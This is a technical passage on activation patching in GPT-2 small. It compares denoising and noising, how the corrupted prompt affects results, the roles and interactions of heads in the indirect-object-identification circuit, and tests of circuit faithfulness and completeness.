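L9H9's interaction of about −2.28 on IOI sentences is specific to corrupted prompts with three unrelated names. With another kind of corrupted prompt, the same head has a different D, N and INT, even though the model's weights are unchanged. A patch transfers only the difference between two activations, so patching a component that has the same activation on both prompts has no effect in either direction. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, says that the corrupted prompt "essentially defines the task". It uses two corruptions, one that changes the symbol of the correct option and one that changes its content.

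### Four corruptions of one sentence

Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways to corrupt an IOI sentence. Four of them, applied to "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", are:

| Corruption | Names in the corrupted prompt | Right answer | What patching can trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the two names' roles | Mary and John … Mary | John, named second | The answer's name and its position |
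| Change the names' positions, keeping the pattern of repetition | John and Mary … Mary | John, named first | The answer's name, but not its position |
| Change one name | Mary and John … Alice | None | Whether a name repeats at all |
| Replace all the names | Alice and Bob … Carol | None | Everything that depends on the names |

Under the role swap, a head with a large effect could be carrying the name or the position. Wang and colleagues separated the two for the heads that detect the repeated name. When they patched in those heads' outputs from sentences with altered position information, the logit difference dropped by at least 88% of the drop from patching the S-inhibition heads. When they used sentences with a different repeated name in the same position, it dropped by less than 8% of that amount. These heads therefore mostly pass on the position where the repeated name first appeared.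 The corruption in the table's second row leaves that position unchanged, so both denoising and noising with it would probably miss these heads.

Zhang and Nanda measured how much the choice of corrupted prompt matters within denoising alone. They tested every head in GPT-2 small on 500 sentences and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. Using the role swap and scoring by logit difference, they detected three of the four S-inhibition heads but only one of the three name movers, which copy a name from the sentence into the prediction. When they instead replaced the first two names and kept the last, as in "Alice and Bob … John", they detected all three name movers and no S-inhibition heads.

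Denoising no longer identifies the S-inhibition heads, and L5H5 has almost no denoising effect, because the corrupted sentence has no "Mary" for the name movers to copy. Restoring a name mover still has an effect because its output already carries "Mary".

### Narrow changes and wide changes

Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with narrow changes to the prompt when searching for components. Denoising tends to find too few components and noising too many, and in their experience a narrow change makes denoising more sensitive and noising less sensitive.

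The choice of corrupted prompt affects the disagreement between denoising and noising because it determines how many of the model's components differ between the two prompts. A denoising patch restores one component while the other differences remain, so it is more likely to restore the behaviour when there are fewer differences. A noising patch can break the behaviour only by introducing a difference, so fewer patches break it when fewer components differ.

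In Zhang and Nanda's role-swapped sentence, "Mary" is still available to copy, and the model uses the same heads to pick the other name. Restoring the values of the S-inhibition heads, which are the content those heads pass on, brought the normalised logit difference back to 1.04, a full recovery. The same heads had no detectable effect when patched one at a time in "Alice and Bob … John".

A small truth table also shows a limit to the advice. Suppose the corrupted prompt changes only input A and leaves B on:

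| Structure | Clean score | Corrupted score | D and N of A | D and N of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A AND B | 1 | 0 | Both 1 | Both 0 |
| A OR B | 1 | 1 | Both 0 | Both 0 |

Denoising and noising now agree in both rows. For AND, both find A, and both would find B with a second corrupted prompt that changes only B. For OR, the corrupted prompt no longer breaks the behaviour, so neither finds anything. Narrow changes therefore help with AND-like structures but can completely hide OR-like ones. To confirm a whole circuit, Heimersheim and Nanda instead recommend a wide set of prompts that varies everything the circuit is supposed to use.

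Wide corruptions also make it harder for denoising to detect negative effects when the score is a probability. In Zhang and Nanda's clean runs, the average probability of the right name was 0.481. The role swap lowered it to 0.03, and replacing all three names lowered it to 0.0005. A probability cannot fall below zero, so the average D cannot be lower than −0.03 with the role swap or −0.0005 with three new names, which leaves denoising almost no room to show a negative effect. With the role swap, it missed L11H10, one of two heads in the IOI circuit that work against the right answer, and with three new names it missed both. Noising starts from 0.481, so it has room to show a rise. The logit difference has no such floor, and with it denoising found both heads under either corruption.

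### A bound on the interaction

Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove a result that connects the size of INT to the distance between the two prompts' activations. Let δ_M be the change in the component's output from the corrupted to the clean prompt. Let δ_B be the change in its bypass, which is everything else in the residual stream at that point. Let Ψ be the function that turns that residual stream into the score. Then

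INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × max ‖∇²Ψ‖

The residual streams of the four runs are the corners of a parallelogram. ∇²Ψ is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, which measures its curvature. H̄ is the average of that matrix over the parallelogram, and the bound uses the largest size of ∇²Ψ there. The interaction is at most the distance the component moves, times the distance the rest moves, times the strongest curvature of the computation that follows.

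D is the change in score when the component moves from its corrupted to its clean value with the rest corrupted, and N is the change for the same move with the rest clean. They differ only if the slope along δ_M changes as the rest moves along δ_B. A second derivative measures that change, and integrating it over the parallelogram gives INT.

A one-dimensional example makes the scaling visible. Take Ψ(x) = x + x², with x = 0 in the corrupted run:

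| Component moves by | Rest moves by | D | N | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 2 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

N is twice D in the first row but only 10% larger in the second, although the component changes by the same amount in both. The relative gap between N and D shrinks mainly when the *rest* of the model changes less. Shrinking the component's own change mostly reduces D and N alike.

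The formula applies only when Ψ is smooth, so it covers GPT-2 and Llama, whose activation functions are smooth, but not toy networks built from ReLU, which has a sharp bend.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested one of the three factors, distance, directly. For six heads in the IOI circuit, they moved the patched activation gradually from its clean value to its corrupted one, and the absolute value of INT grew roughly in proportion to the distance. INT became more negative for L9H9 and more positive for the S-inhibition head L8H6, so distance affects the size of an interaction but does not determine its sign.

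The bound is also only an upper limit. Two very different prompts can have an INT of 0 if the later computation adds the two changes, as in the 99 of 129 Tracr programs that showed no interaction. Even in the other 30, INT was 0 in nearly half of the cases where patching a component changed the output. An interaction can arise in these programs only when an operation, such as a comparison of two counts, uses the patched component together with something else that the corruption changed. If the corrupted input changes only one of the counts, patching that count has the same effect in both directions.

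### How closely the two rankings agree, task by task

Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked all attention heads in GPT-2 small by mean D and again by mean N, then computed the Spearman correlation between the rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Task | What the corrupted prompt changes | Could either prompt serve as the clean one? | Correlation |
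|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | One word, between singular and plural | Yes | 0.996 |
| IOI, swapped names | Which of the two names is the answer | Yes | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | A profession, replaced by "man" or "woman" | No, the profession sentence is the clean one | 0.603 |
| Greater-than | The last two digits of the starting year, replaced by 01 | No, 01 is always corrupted | 0.513 |
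| IOI, three unrelated names | All the names | No, the corrupted prompt has no right answer | 0.509 |

(The descriptions of the gender-bias prompts follow *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), which sets out the usual versions of these tasks.)

In larger models, the correlations for the last two tasks fell even lower, to 0.15 for IOI with three unrelated names in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 for greater-than in GPT-2 XL. Some of that drop may matter little, because a rank correlation gives a head with almost no effect the same weight as the most important one. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads, so changes in the order of the irrelevant ones can lower the correlation a lot.

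Vaidvanathan and colleagues use the bound to explain the table. On their reading, the more alike the two prompts are in meaning, the less the component and its bypass move, and the closer the rankings. This is plausible, but the greater-than task doesn't fit it well. Its corrupted prompt changes a single two-digit token, no more text than the agreement task changes, yet its correlation is about half as high. The bound concerns distances between activations rather than texts, so greater-than could still involve larger movements inside the model. Testing that would require measuring δ_M and δ_B on every task.

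The same explanation is more convincing for the near-equality that Vig and colleagues found in 2020. One of their prompts is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which the model can continue with "was caring" or "was screaming". The edited prompt changes only "she" to "he". Vig and colleagues patched the attention weights of single heads and plotted the two effects against each other for every head and every example. The fitted line for N against D had a slope of 1.04 and an intercept of 0.00, with an R² of 0.78. (They left one outlier off the plot, a case where D was 0.60 and N was 1.07.)

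The pronoun swap raised the ratio of the two continuations' probabilities by only about 25% on average in GPT-2 small. In the same paper's profession sentences, replacing words like "nurse" with "man" multiplied the ratio of the pronouns' probabilities more than a hundredfold. The effects of patching neurons one at a time in these sentences summed to 4.0, while patching them all together had an effect of 112.3. Part of this gap arises because contributions that add in logits multiply in a ratio of probabilities. Still, the near-equality found with one corruption may not hold with another, even within one model and one kind of bias.

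### When each prompt has its own right answer

The third column of the table suggests a different explanation for the two high correlations. In *How to Think About Activation Patching*, Nanda points out that IOI with swapped names is symmetric. Both runs use the same circuit on different names, so the experiment would work about as well if a researcher exchanged the labels "clean" and "corrupted".

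Let p be the prompt in which John gives the drink and q the same prompt with Mary giving it. Write F(x, y) for logit("Mary") − logit("John") when the model runs on prompt x and the component has its activation from prompt y. With p as the clean prompt, the score is F, and

D = F(q, p) − F(q, q)

N = F(p, p) − F(p, q)

With q as the clean prompt, the right answer is "John", so the score is −F. Marking this ordering with a prime,

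D′ = −F(p, q) + F(p, p) = N

N′ = −F(q, q) + F(q, p) = D

INT′ = N′ − D′ = D − N = −INT

Denoising in one ordering is the same experiment as noising in the other and gives the same result. If a dataset contains both orderings of every pair, then mean D and mean N both equal (D + N)/2 averaged over the pairs, so the mean of INT is zero. This follows from algebra alone, so it holds for any network, any component and any pair of prompts, even if the computation is nonlinear.

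An invented head with a strong interaction shows what the averaging does:

| Clean prompt | Clean score | Corrupted score | Score after denoising | Score after noising | D | N | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 3.6 | −3.6 | −3.5 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 1.1 | +1.0 |
| q | 3.6 | −3.6 | −2.5 | 3.5 | 1.1 | 0.1 | −1.0 |
| Mean | 3.6 | −3.6 | −3.0 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

The head looks AND-like in one ordering and OR-like in the other, as expected from De Morgan's law. On average, it looks additive.

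If a generator is equally likely to produce either ordering, mean D and mean N are equal in expectation and differ only by sampling noise, even if the dataset does not deliberately pair the orderings. The score must change sign when the labels change, as the logit difference between the two answers does. The probability of the right answer does not meet this requirement, because it is the probability of "Mary" in one ordering and of "John" in the other. The identity also does not apply to the three-name corruption, because the Alice, Bob and Carol sentence cannot be used as the clean prompt.

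Zhang and Nanda's work on factual recall meets the conditions. Their dataset has 145 pairs of prompts, and they use each prompt as both the clean one and the corrupted one. They ran only denoising, but noising would have given the same logit-difference averages on this dataset. Normalising does not affect this, because the gap between the two ordinary runs is the same in both orderings.

A correlation near 1 between mean D and mean N could have at least two causes. The components may have nearly the same effect in both directions on each pair, or they may have large interactions that cancel across orderings. The correlations of 0.996 and 0.919 compare means on tasks where cancellation is possible, so they don't distinguish these cases. The same caution applies to Vaidvanathan and colleagues' claim that INT "collapses" when the names are swapped, a change that also drops the induction heads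 from the top of the noising ranking. In a balanced dataset, the mean of INT would collapse even if INT were large in every pair.

Using the same ordering for every pair, such as singular sentences as clean and plural ones as corrupted, removes the forced cancellation, as does averaging the absolute value of INT over pairs. Vig and colleagues' plot is stronger evidence of agreement because each point is one head on one example, so opposite interactions in different examples would appear as scatter around the line instead of cancelling in an average.

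## Both directions applied to GPT-2's name-completion circuit

Corrupted prompts with three unrelated names avoid the cancellation that affects swapped names. The IOI circuit is also useful because its heads' roles were known before anyone measured D and N for each head, so the two measurements can be compared with an independent account of what each head does.

### The seven kinds of heads

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They looked first for heads that write directly to the logits, then for heads that change where those heads attend, and so on towards the early layers. The 26 heads they found fall into seven kinds:

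| Kind | Heads | Role in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | L2H2, L4H11 | At the word after the first "John", record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token | L0H1, L0H10, L3H0 | At the second "John", attend to the first one and pass on its position |
| Induction | L5H5, L5H8, L5H9, L6H9 | Do the same job, using the record left by the previous-token heads |
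| S-inhibition | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | Carry this information to the final word and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | At the final word, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Backup name mover | L9H0, L9H7, L10H1, L10H2, L10H6, L10H10, L11H2, L11H9 | Write names to the output after a knockout of the name movers |
| Negative name mover | L10H7, L11H10 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |

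The "S" in "S-inhibition heads" stands for the subject of the sentence, here "John". These heads pass on both the repeated name and the position of its first occurrence, and the position has the larger effect.

To check that the name movers copy names in general, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five predicted tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The negative name movers scored 98% on the same test with the sign of their output reversed. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads make the model less confident, which would lower its training loss when its answer is wrong.

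### How group knockouts revealed the backups

To check whether other heads could also copy the name, Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers at once, replacing their outputs with averages over three-name sentences. The logit difference fell by only 5%, though it should have collapsed if no other heads could copy the name. They then repeated path patching with the three heads still knocked out and selected the eight heads with the largest direct effects on the logits.

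Of these eight backup heads, four behave much like name movers, two attend equally to both names, one mostly copies from the first "John", and one attends to the second "John". A head outside the other groups counted as a backup if its direct effect after the knockout exceeded 2%, which was an arbitrary cut-off.

### D and N for every head in the circuit

Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured D and N for all 144 heads on their 1,000 prompt pairs, patching each head's output at every token position. Rank 1 is the most helpful head, and rank 144 is the most harmful.

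| Head | Kind | D | D rank | N | N rank | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 | 1 | 0.294 | 12 | −2.281 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 | 2 | −0.473 | 142 | −1.558 |
| L10H0 | Name mover | 0.821 | 3 | 0.378 | 10 | −0.443 |
| L10H10 | Backup | 0.481 | 4 | 0.113 | 20 | −0.368 |
| L10H6 | Backup | 0.309 | 5 | 0.177 | 15 | −0.132 |
| L10H1 | Backup | 0.257 | 6 | 0.110 | 21 | −0.146 |
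| L9H7 | Backup | 0.154 | 9 | 0.336 | 11 | 0.181 |
| L10H2 | Backup | 0.126 | 11 | 0.052 | 29 | −0.074 |
| L9H0 | Backup | 0.076 | 12 | −0.024 | 128 | −0.100 |
| L11H9 | Backup | 0.030 | 16 | 0.045 | 33 | 0.015 |
| L11H2 | Backup | −0.361 | 142 | −0.359 | 141 | 0.002 |
| L8H10 | S-inhibition | 0.254 | 7 | 0.960 | 4 | 0.706 |
| L7H9 | S-inhibition | 0.197 | 8 | 0.991 | 3 | 0.794 |
| L7H3 | S-inhibition | 0.127 | 10 | 0.505 | 6 | 0.378 |
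| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 133 | 1.214 | 1 | 1.236 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 | 19 | 1.082 | 2 | 1.062 |
| L5H9 | Induction | 0.006 | 32 | 0.380 | 9 | 0.374 |
| L6H9 | Induction | 0.001 | 52 | 0.443 | 8 | 0.442 |
| L5H8 | Induction | 0.001 | 59 | 0.106 | 22 | 0.106 |
| L3H0 | Duplicate-token | 0.000 | 63 | 0.544 | 5 | 0.544 |
| L0H10 | Duplicate-token | −0.012 | 129 | 0.172 | 16 | 0.184 |
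| L0H1 | Duplicate-token | −0.142 | 139 | 0.181 | 14 | 0.322 |
| L4H11 | Previous-token | 0.001 | 62 | 0.451 | 7 | 0.451 |
| L2H2 | Previous-token | −0.008 | 123 | 0.059 | 26 | 0.067 |
| L11H10 | Negative name mover | −0.849 | 143 | −0.828 | 143 | 0.021 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 144 | −1.249 | 144 | 0.365 |

The averages are precise, with 95% confidence intervals of ±0.073 or narrower, but the ranks should be read with more care. L5H5 ranks nineteenth by D with an effect of only 0.020, so the order of the heads below it reflects tiny differences. The ranks also use the sign of the effect, so L10H7 is last in both directions even though, by absolute size, its D is the second largest in the model and its N is the largest.

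### Why name movers rank low under noising

The D values of the three name movers add up to 4.481, more than GPT-2 small's average logit difference of 3.56. Their N values add up to only 0.199. When L9H9 is restored in the corrupted run, it is the only head that writes "Mary". The negative name movers probably can't counter it, because the corrupted sentence contains no "Mary" for them to attend to. In the clean run, other heads also write "Mary", so losing L9H9 matters much less.

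L9H6 falls furthest in rank of any head in the circuit, from second to 142nd. Corrupting it in the clean run raises the logit difference by 0.473. Yet when Wang and colleagues corrupted only its direct route to the logits, leaving the other heads unchanged, the logit difference fell sharply. L9H6 therefore supports "Mary" in the clean run, but later heads more than compensate for its loss when their outputs can change.

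L10H7 appears to compensate for the corrupted name movers more than the eight backup heads combined. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that corrupting L10H7 raises the logit difference by 1.25 when the name movers are clean and lowers it by 0.27 when they are corrupted. Corrupting the name movers therefore shifts L10H7's contribution by about 1.52 in favour of the right answer. The same shifts for the eight backups, measured one head at a time, total 1.06. (These figures leave out interactions among three or more heads, so they are not exact shares of the compensation.) Much of the apparent repair therefore comes from a loss of opposition to the right answer, as *Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues for self-repair more generally.

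The four backups that behave like name movers follow the same pattern on a smaller scale. L10H10, L10H6, L10H1 and L9H0 rank between 4 and 12 under denoising but between 15 and 128 under noising.

All three circuit heads in layer 11 show almost no interaction, with an INT of 0.021 or less, probably because only one MLP and the final layer normalisation come after them. Their low INT also suggests that the final normalisation explains little of L9H9's INT, since their outputs pass through it too.

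### Why the heads that detect the repeated name rank low under denoising

The nine previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads have D values between −0.142 and 0.020. Under noising, all nine rank in the top 26, and five are in the top 13. The S-inhibition head L8H6 rises the most of any head in the circuit, from 133rd to first.

Noising any of these heads replaces part of the signal that "John" is repeated with activations from a prompt that repeats no name, so the name movers attend more to "John". Denoising them fails at one of two points in the chain:

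- **Previous-token heads.** The clean output records that "John" came before a certain word. In the corrupted run, the induction heads have to match such records against the current name, "Carol". Nothing matches, so the detection step has nothing to work on.
- **Duplicate-token, induction and S-inhibition heads.** The clean output already contains the result of the detection, so restoring it does supply a position to avoid. But with no "Mary" to copy, the name movers can only shift their attention between "Alice" and "Bob".

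Swapping the names hides the early heads for another reason. If every "Mary" becomes "John" and vice versa, the position signal is the same in both prompts, so patching it has little effect in either direction.

This would explain why all four induction heads, even L5H5, dropped out of the noising top 26 when Vaidvanathan and colleagues swapped the names. Cancellation between the two orderings of a prompt pair is not enough to explain their absence, because a head with a large N in one ordering would still have a sizeable average.

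### Where the AND and OR labels fall short

It is tempting to read a negative INT as redundancy, as in an OR, and a positive INT as dependence, as in an AND. The backups show the problem with the first reading. If they were redundant with the name movers, corrupting the name movers should increase their N. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured this change, the cross-component term xINT, for each backup:

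| Backup | INT | N with name movers clean | N with name movers corrupted | Change (xINT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L10H10 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 0.098 | −0.015 |
| L10H1 | −0.146 | 0.110 | 0.127 | +0.017 |
| L9H0 | −0.100 | −0.024 | −0.015 | +0.009 |
| L10H6 | −0.132 | 0.177 | 0.274 | +0.097 |
| L10H2 | −0.074 | 0.052 | 0.312 | +0.260 |
| L11H9 | 0.015 | 0.045 | 0.111 | +0.066 |
| L9H7 | 0.181 | 0.336 | 0.364 | +0.028 |
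| L11H2 | 0.002 | −0.359 | 0.237 | +0.596 |

The first three heads have a clearly negative INT but barely interact with the name movers. L11H2, whose INT is almost zero, responds most strongly. It works against the right answer in the intact model and supports it once the name movers fail. INT measures a head's interaction with everything else at once, so a negative value doesn't show which other heads are responsible.

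Two of the backups, L9H0 and L9H7, cannot respond directly to the knockout, because heads in the same layer work in parallel and no name mover is in an earlier layer. L10H10 and L10H1 come after two of the name movers and could have responded, but hardly did. Wang and colleagues selected backups by the size of their direct effect *after* the knockout, not by how much it had grown, so these heads could have qualified if they had been contributing all along.

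A positive INT is just as ambiguous. L5H5 and L10H7 both have one, L5H5 because it helps more in the clean run and L10H7 because it does less harm there.

L5H5 and L10H7 also interact differently with the S-inhibition heads. The cross-component term with L8H6 is −0.503 for L5H5 and +0.630 for L10H7. The S-inhibition heads direct L10H7 towards "Mary", as they do the name movers, so L10H7 does its full damage only when those heads are intact. Corrupting L8H6 halves that damage, from 1.25 to 0.62.

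L10H7 and L8H6 are not substitutes for each other, even though their cross-component term is positive, as it would be for an OR. If a is the S-inhibition signal and b is the negative head, a joint contribution of −ab to the score is an AND with a harmful result. An OR is a + b − ab, which has the same product term and therefore the same sign of interaction. We cannot tell from the sign alone whether two heads do the same useful job or do harm together. The term is positive for all eight pairings of S-inhibition and negative heads, ranging from 0.112 to 0.630.

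### Removing name movers and backups together

Two other studies from 2026 tested combinations of heads in this circuit. Both used ablation, so neither has a D to report. The methods also differ in ways that affect the numbers:

| Study | Replacement for a head's output | Sentences tested |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Average over three-name sentences with the same template | Many, from 15 templates |
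| Vaidvanathan and colleagues | Its output on a matched three-name sentence | 1,000 pairs |
| Gong and colleagues | Zeros | 96 in each of four samples, from one template |
| Aghilar and colleagues | Average over 30 three-name sentences | 30 in each of five samples |

Gong and colleagues added up the effects of ablating each head separately and compared the total with the effect of ablating the heads together. In their experiment, the intact model's logit difference was 2.57.

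| Ablated heads | Sum of single effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Ablating either group lowers the logit difference by about 0.3, but ablating both lowers it by more than twice the sum of the two separate drops. The two groups are therefore OR-like, even though several of the individual backups are not. Ablating all eleven heads still leaves about half of the logit difference, so the overlap extends beyond these groups. Ablating the name-mover group alone lowers the logit difference by 0.28, or 11%, compared with the 5% drop that Wang and colleagues found. The different templates and replacement values may explain this discrepancy.

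Gong and colleagues also measured how much each group writes directly towards the right name and away from the wrong one:

| Heads | Intact model | After ablating the name movers |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| The other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |

The backups gain 1.11 and the other heads gain 1.17, so about half of the compensation comes from heads not listed as backups. Those other heads include the two negative name movers, which fits the change in L10H7's effect. The table also shows that the backups already contribute in the intact model.

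The backups respond gradually. The average effect of ablating a backup rose from 0.046 with no name movers removed to 0.059, 0.083 and 0.102 as the researchers removed one, two and then three. To test whether this response matters, they removed the name movers and held the backups at their outputs from the intact model. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57, so the backups support the behaviour partly by changing their outputs.

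Heads can be ranked by how much their ablation effect grows after this removal. This ranking placed a randomly chosen documented backup above a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time, compared with 60.3% for a ranking by ordinary single ablation. When the ranking was based on removing other sets of three heads, matched for depth and for the damage their removal caused, the figure was about 40%, so the result depended on which heads were removed.

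Even so, only four of the top eight heads in the growth ranking are on the original list of backups. This doesn't necessarily count against the method, because the list depends on an arbitrary cut-off. Gong and colleagues also searched the intact model for heads that attend to the right name and copy names but contribute little to the output. Three of the five they found were documented backups, and the other two, L11H1 and L11H6, were not.

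### Synergy and redundancy between pairs of heads

Aghilar and colleagues also averaged their synergy and redundancy scores by type of pair. Each score is the largest value across all 256 ways of keeping or ablating the other eight heads in their set of ten, so a pair can have both, in different contexts. They later extended the analysis to 26 heads:

| Pair of kinds | Synergy, 10 heads | Redundancy, 10 heads | Synergy, 26 heads | Redundancy, 26 heads |
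|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction and S-inhibition | 0.383 | 0.003 | 0.475 | 0.045 |
| Duplicate-token and S-inhibition | 0.266 | 0.000 | 0.204 | 0.146 |
| Duplicate-token and induction | 0.000 | 0.226 | 0.198 | 0.244 |
| Two name movers | 0.272 | 0.165 | 0.203 | 0.236 |
| Two S-inhibition heads | 0.200 | 0.039 | 0.148 | 0.158 |

Induction heads remain strongly synergistic with S-inhibition heads, which agrees with the negative cross-component terms that Vaidvanathan and colleagues found for the same kinds of heads. The two papers use opposite signs, so a negative xINT corresponds to synergy. Most of the other contrasts weaken in the larger set. The paper describes pairs with the same role as mainly redundant, but its ten-head scores show more synergy than redundancy for name movers and S-inhibition heads.

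The scores from the 26-head analysis are probably rough. Both analyses include the same six pairs of S-inhibition heads, and the 26-head analysis allows every context from the smaller one and many more. Each pair's largest synergy therefore should not fall, yet the average across the six pairs fell from 0.200 to 0.148, probably because 26 heads have about 67 million combinations, too many to test in full. The 26 heads also differ slightly from the original circuit, with L5H6, L11H3 and L11H6 in place of three of the documented backup heads.

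Results for single heads disagree more sharply. Aghilar and colleagues report that patching one head at a time barely detects L9H9 and L10H0, with scores of −0.052 and −0.235, but denoising ranks these heads first and third. The results differ because denoising inserts L9H9's finished clean output, which already contains "Mary", whereas Aghilar and colleagues stop ablating L9H9 while the other nine heads remain ablated. L9H9 then has to compute a new output without the S-inhibition heads that normally direct its attention away from "John".

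L10H7's effect even changes sign between the two methods. In the 26-head analysis, restoring it while the other 25 heads remain ablated raises the logit difference by 1.052, but denoising it lowers the difference by 1.614. The first result fits the finding that L10H7 helps once the name movers fail.

The redundancy label has the same weakness as the OR label. Pairs of negative name movers and S-inhibition heads score as strongly redundant, with redundancy exceeding synergy by 0.877 on average. Yet neither head could replace the other, because the S-inhibition head directs the negative name mover towards "Mary", and the negative name mover then lowers the logit of "Mary".

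## Testing and discovering whole circuits in both directions

The effects of single heads in the IOI circuit do not add up to the effect of the whole circuit, and neither do the effects of pairs. To test whether the circuit's 26 heads carry out the task, a researcher has to patch all of them together or patch everything else together. Each patch can be denoising or noising, which gives four experiments. Some of these are the same experiment, but only in a special case.

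### When two experiments produce the same state

Suppose the activations in a set S and the remaining activations R together make up everything that one layer passes on. S could be the residual stream after layer 6 at some token positions, and R the stream at all the others. Denoising S starts from the corrupted run and makes S clean. Noising R starts from the clean run and makes R corrupted. Both leave S clean and R corrupted, and the later layers compute everything else from that mixture, so the outputs are identical:

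score after denoising S = score after noising R

D(S) + N(R) = Y11 − Y00

This extends the identity from the two-input truth tables to sets. If denoising S recovers 90% of the gap, noising R must lose the other 10%. "S is sufficient to restore the behaviour" and "R is not necessary to maintain it" are then the same result, so a researcher who runs both experiments has only one piece of evidence. Noising S and denoising R are likewise the same experiment.

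R has to contain everything outside S. If S is three attention heads in layer 9, R is the other nine heads plus the residual stream that bypasses all twelve. Noising only the nine heads leaves the stream clean, so the identity fails.

### Why the identity fails across layers

In a circuit that spans several layers, as most do, patched activations stay fixed while unpatched ones are recomputed from their inputs. Suppose A feeds B and B feeds the output, and let S be B and R be A. Denoising B gives an output of 1, because B's clean activation already contains what A contributed. Noising A gives 0, because B is unpatched and recomputes its value from the corrupted A.

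The same thing happens with the roles exchanged. If S is A and R is B, denoising A lets B recompute its clean value, so the output is 1, but noising B holds B at its corrupted value, so the output is 0. For the same reason, Heimersheim and Nanda could restore their "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit from a cross-section but had to leave the full circuit clean when they noised everything else.

### Four tests of one circuit

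Once the identity fails, the four experiments can give four different answers. Call everything outside the circuit its complement.

| Test | Prompt | What the researcher overwrites | A good circuit gives | Property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoise the circuit | Corrupted | The circuit, with clean activations | The behaviour returns | Sufficiency |
| Noise the circuit | Clean | The circuit, with corrupted activations | The behaviour disappears | Necessity |
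| Denoise the complement | Corrupted | Everything else, with clean activations | The behaviour stays absent | Completeness |
| Noise the complement | Clean | Everything else, with corrupted activations | The behaviour stays | Independence |

Small networks show which mistakes each test can detect. In the AND and OR rows below, A and B are parallel inputs to the output.

| Network | Proposed circuit | Denoise circuit | Noise circuit | Denoise complement | Noise complement |
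|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, A to B to output | A only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Chain | B only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Chain | A and B | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| A AND B | A only | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| A OR B | A only | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |

For the chain, patching the proposed circuit cannot separate the three candidates, because they all restore the behaviour when denoised and break it when noised. Only patching the complement shows that two of the three are incomplete. In the AND and OR rows, the results come in matching pairs, as the identity requires for parallel inputs. Half of an OR passes when the complement is noised, and half of an AND passes when the complement is denoised, so both complement tests are needed.

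If a circuit fails the test in which its complement is denoised, the complement may contain a second mechanism, as in the OR case, or a missed stage of the same mechanism, as in the chain case. Missed stages are hard to avoid in a large model, because any late component outside the circuit that depends on the circuit will carry some of its result.

### Faithfulness and completeness

Wang and colleagues defined F(C) as the average logit difference with every head outside a circuit C knocked out, and F(M) as the average for the full model M. They called a circuit faithful if |F(M) − F(C)| was small. This is the noise-the-complement test, with dataset averages in place of corrupted activations. The gap for their IOI circuit was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference of 3.56.

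Faithfulness cannot detect a missing backup. Their example is a model with two identical, separate circuits, C₁ and C₂, whose results it combines with an OR. C₁ alone is perfectly faithful, although the model uses both. Completeness therefore asks that circuit and model stay alike under further damage. For every subset K of the circuit,

incompleteness score = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. If K is empty, this is the faithfulness gap. If K is the whole circuit, it compares a model that has lost only the circuit with one that has lost every head, which turns the noise-the-circuit test into a comparison with a baseline. In the example, choosing K = C₁ leaves the proposed circuit with nothing, while the model still has C₂ and performs the task.

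The 26 heads have too many subsets to test them all, so Wang and colleagues tested only some of them. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small scores. A greedy search that built K one node at a time found scores up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads of several kinds, and the researchers could not interpret them.

They also tried a naive circuit without the backup and negative heads. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, smaller than their proposed circuit's, so a researcher who judged by faithfulness alone would have no reason to look for the backups. Tests with random subsets and whole classes showed that the naive circuit was incomplete. The greedy search did not distinguish the two circuits, since it found similarly large scores for both.

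Chang and Bergen point out that completeness in this sense implies both sufficiency and necessity, but they consider it intractable to test and settle for the two weaker properties. Completeness also does not limit a circuit's size, and the full model is trivially complete. Wang and colleagues therefore added minimality, which requires that for each head there is some set K whose removal makes that head matter. Every head in their circuit passed, some with an effect of only about 1% of the original logit difference.

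Fixing K in advance makes the test cheap. Gong and colleagues took the three name movers as K and compared how much their removal changed the circuit's score and the model's:

| Circuit | Incompleteness |
|---|---|
| Without backups | 0.47 |
| With the eight documented backups | 0.30 |
| With the eight heads whose ablation effect grew most after the removal | 0.24 |
| With the eight heads whose effect was largest after the removal | 0.18 |
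| With eight random heads | 0.50 |

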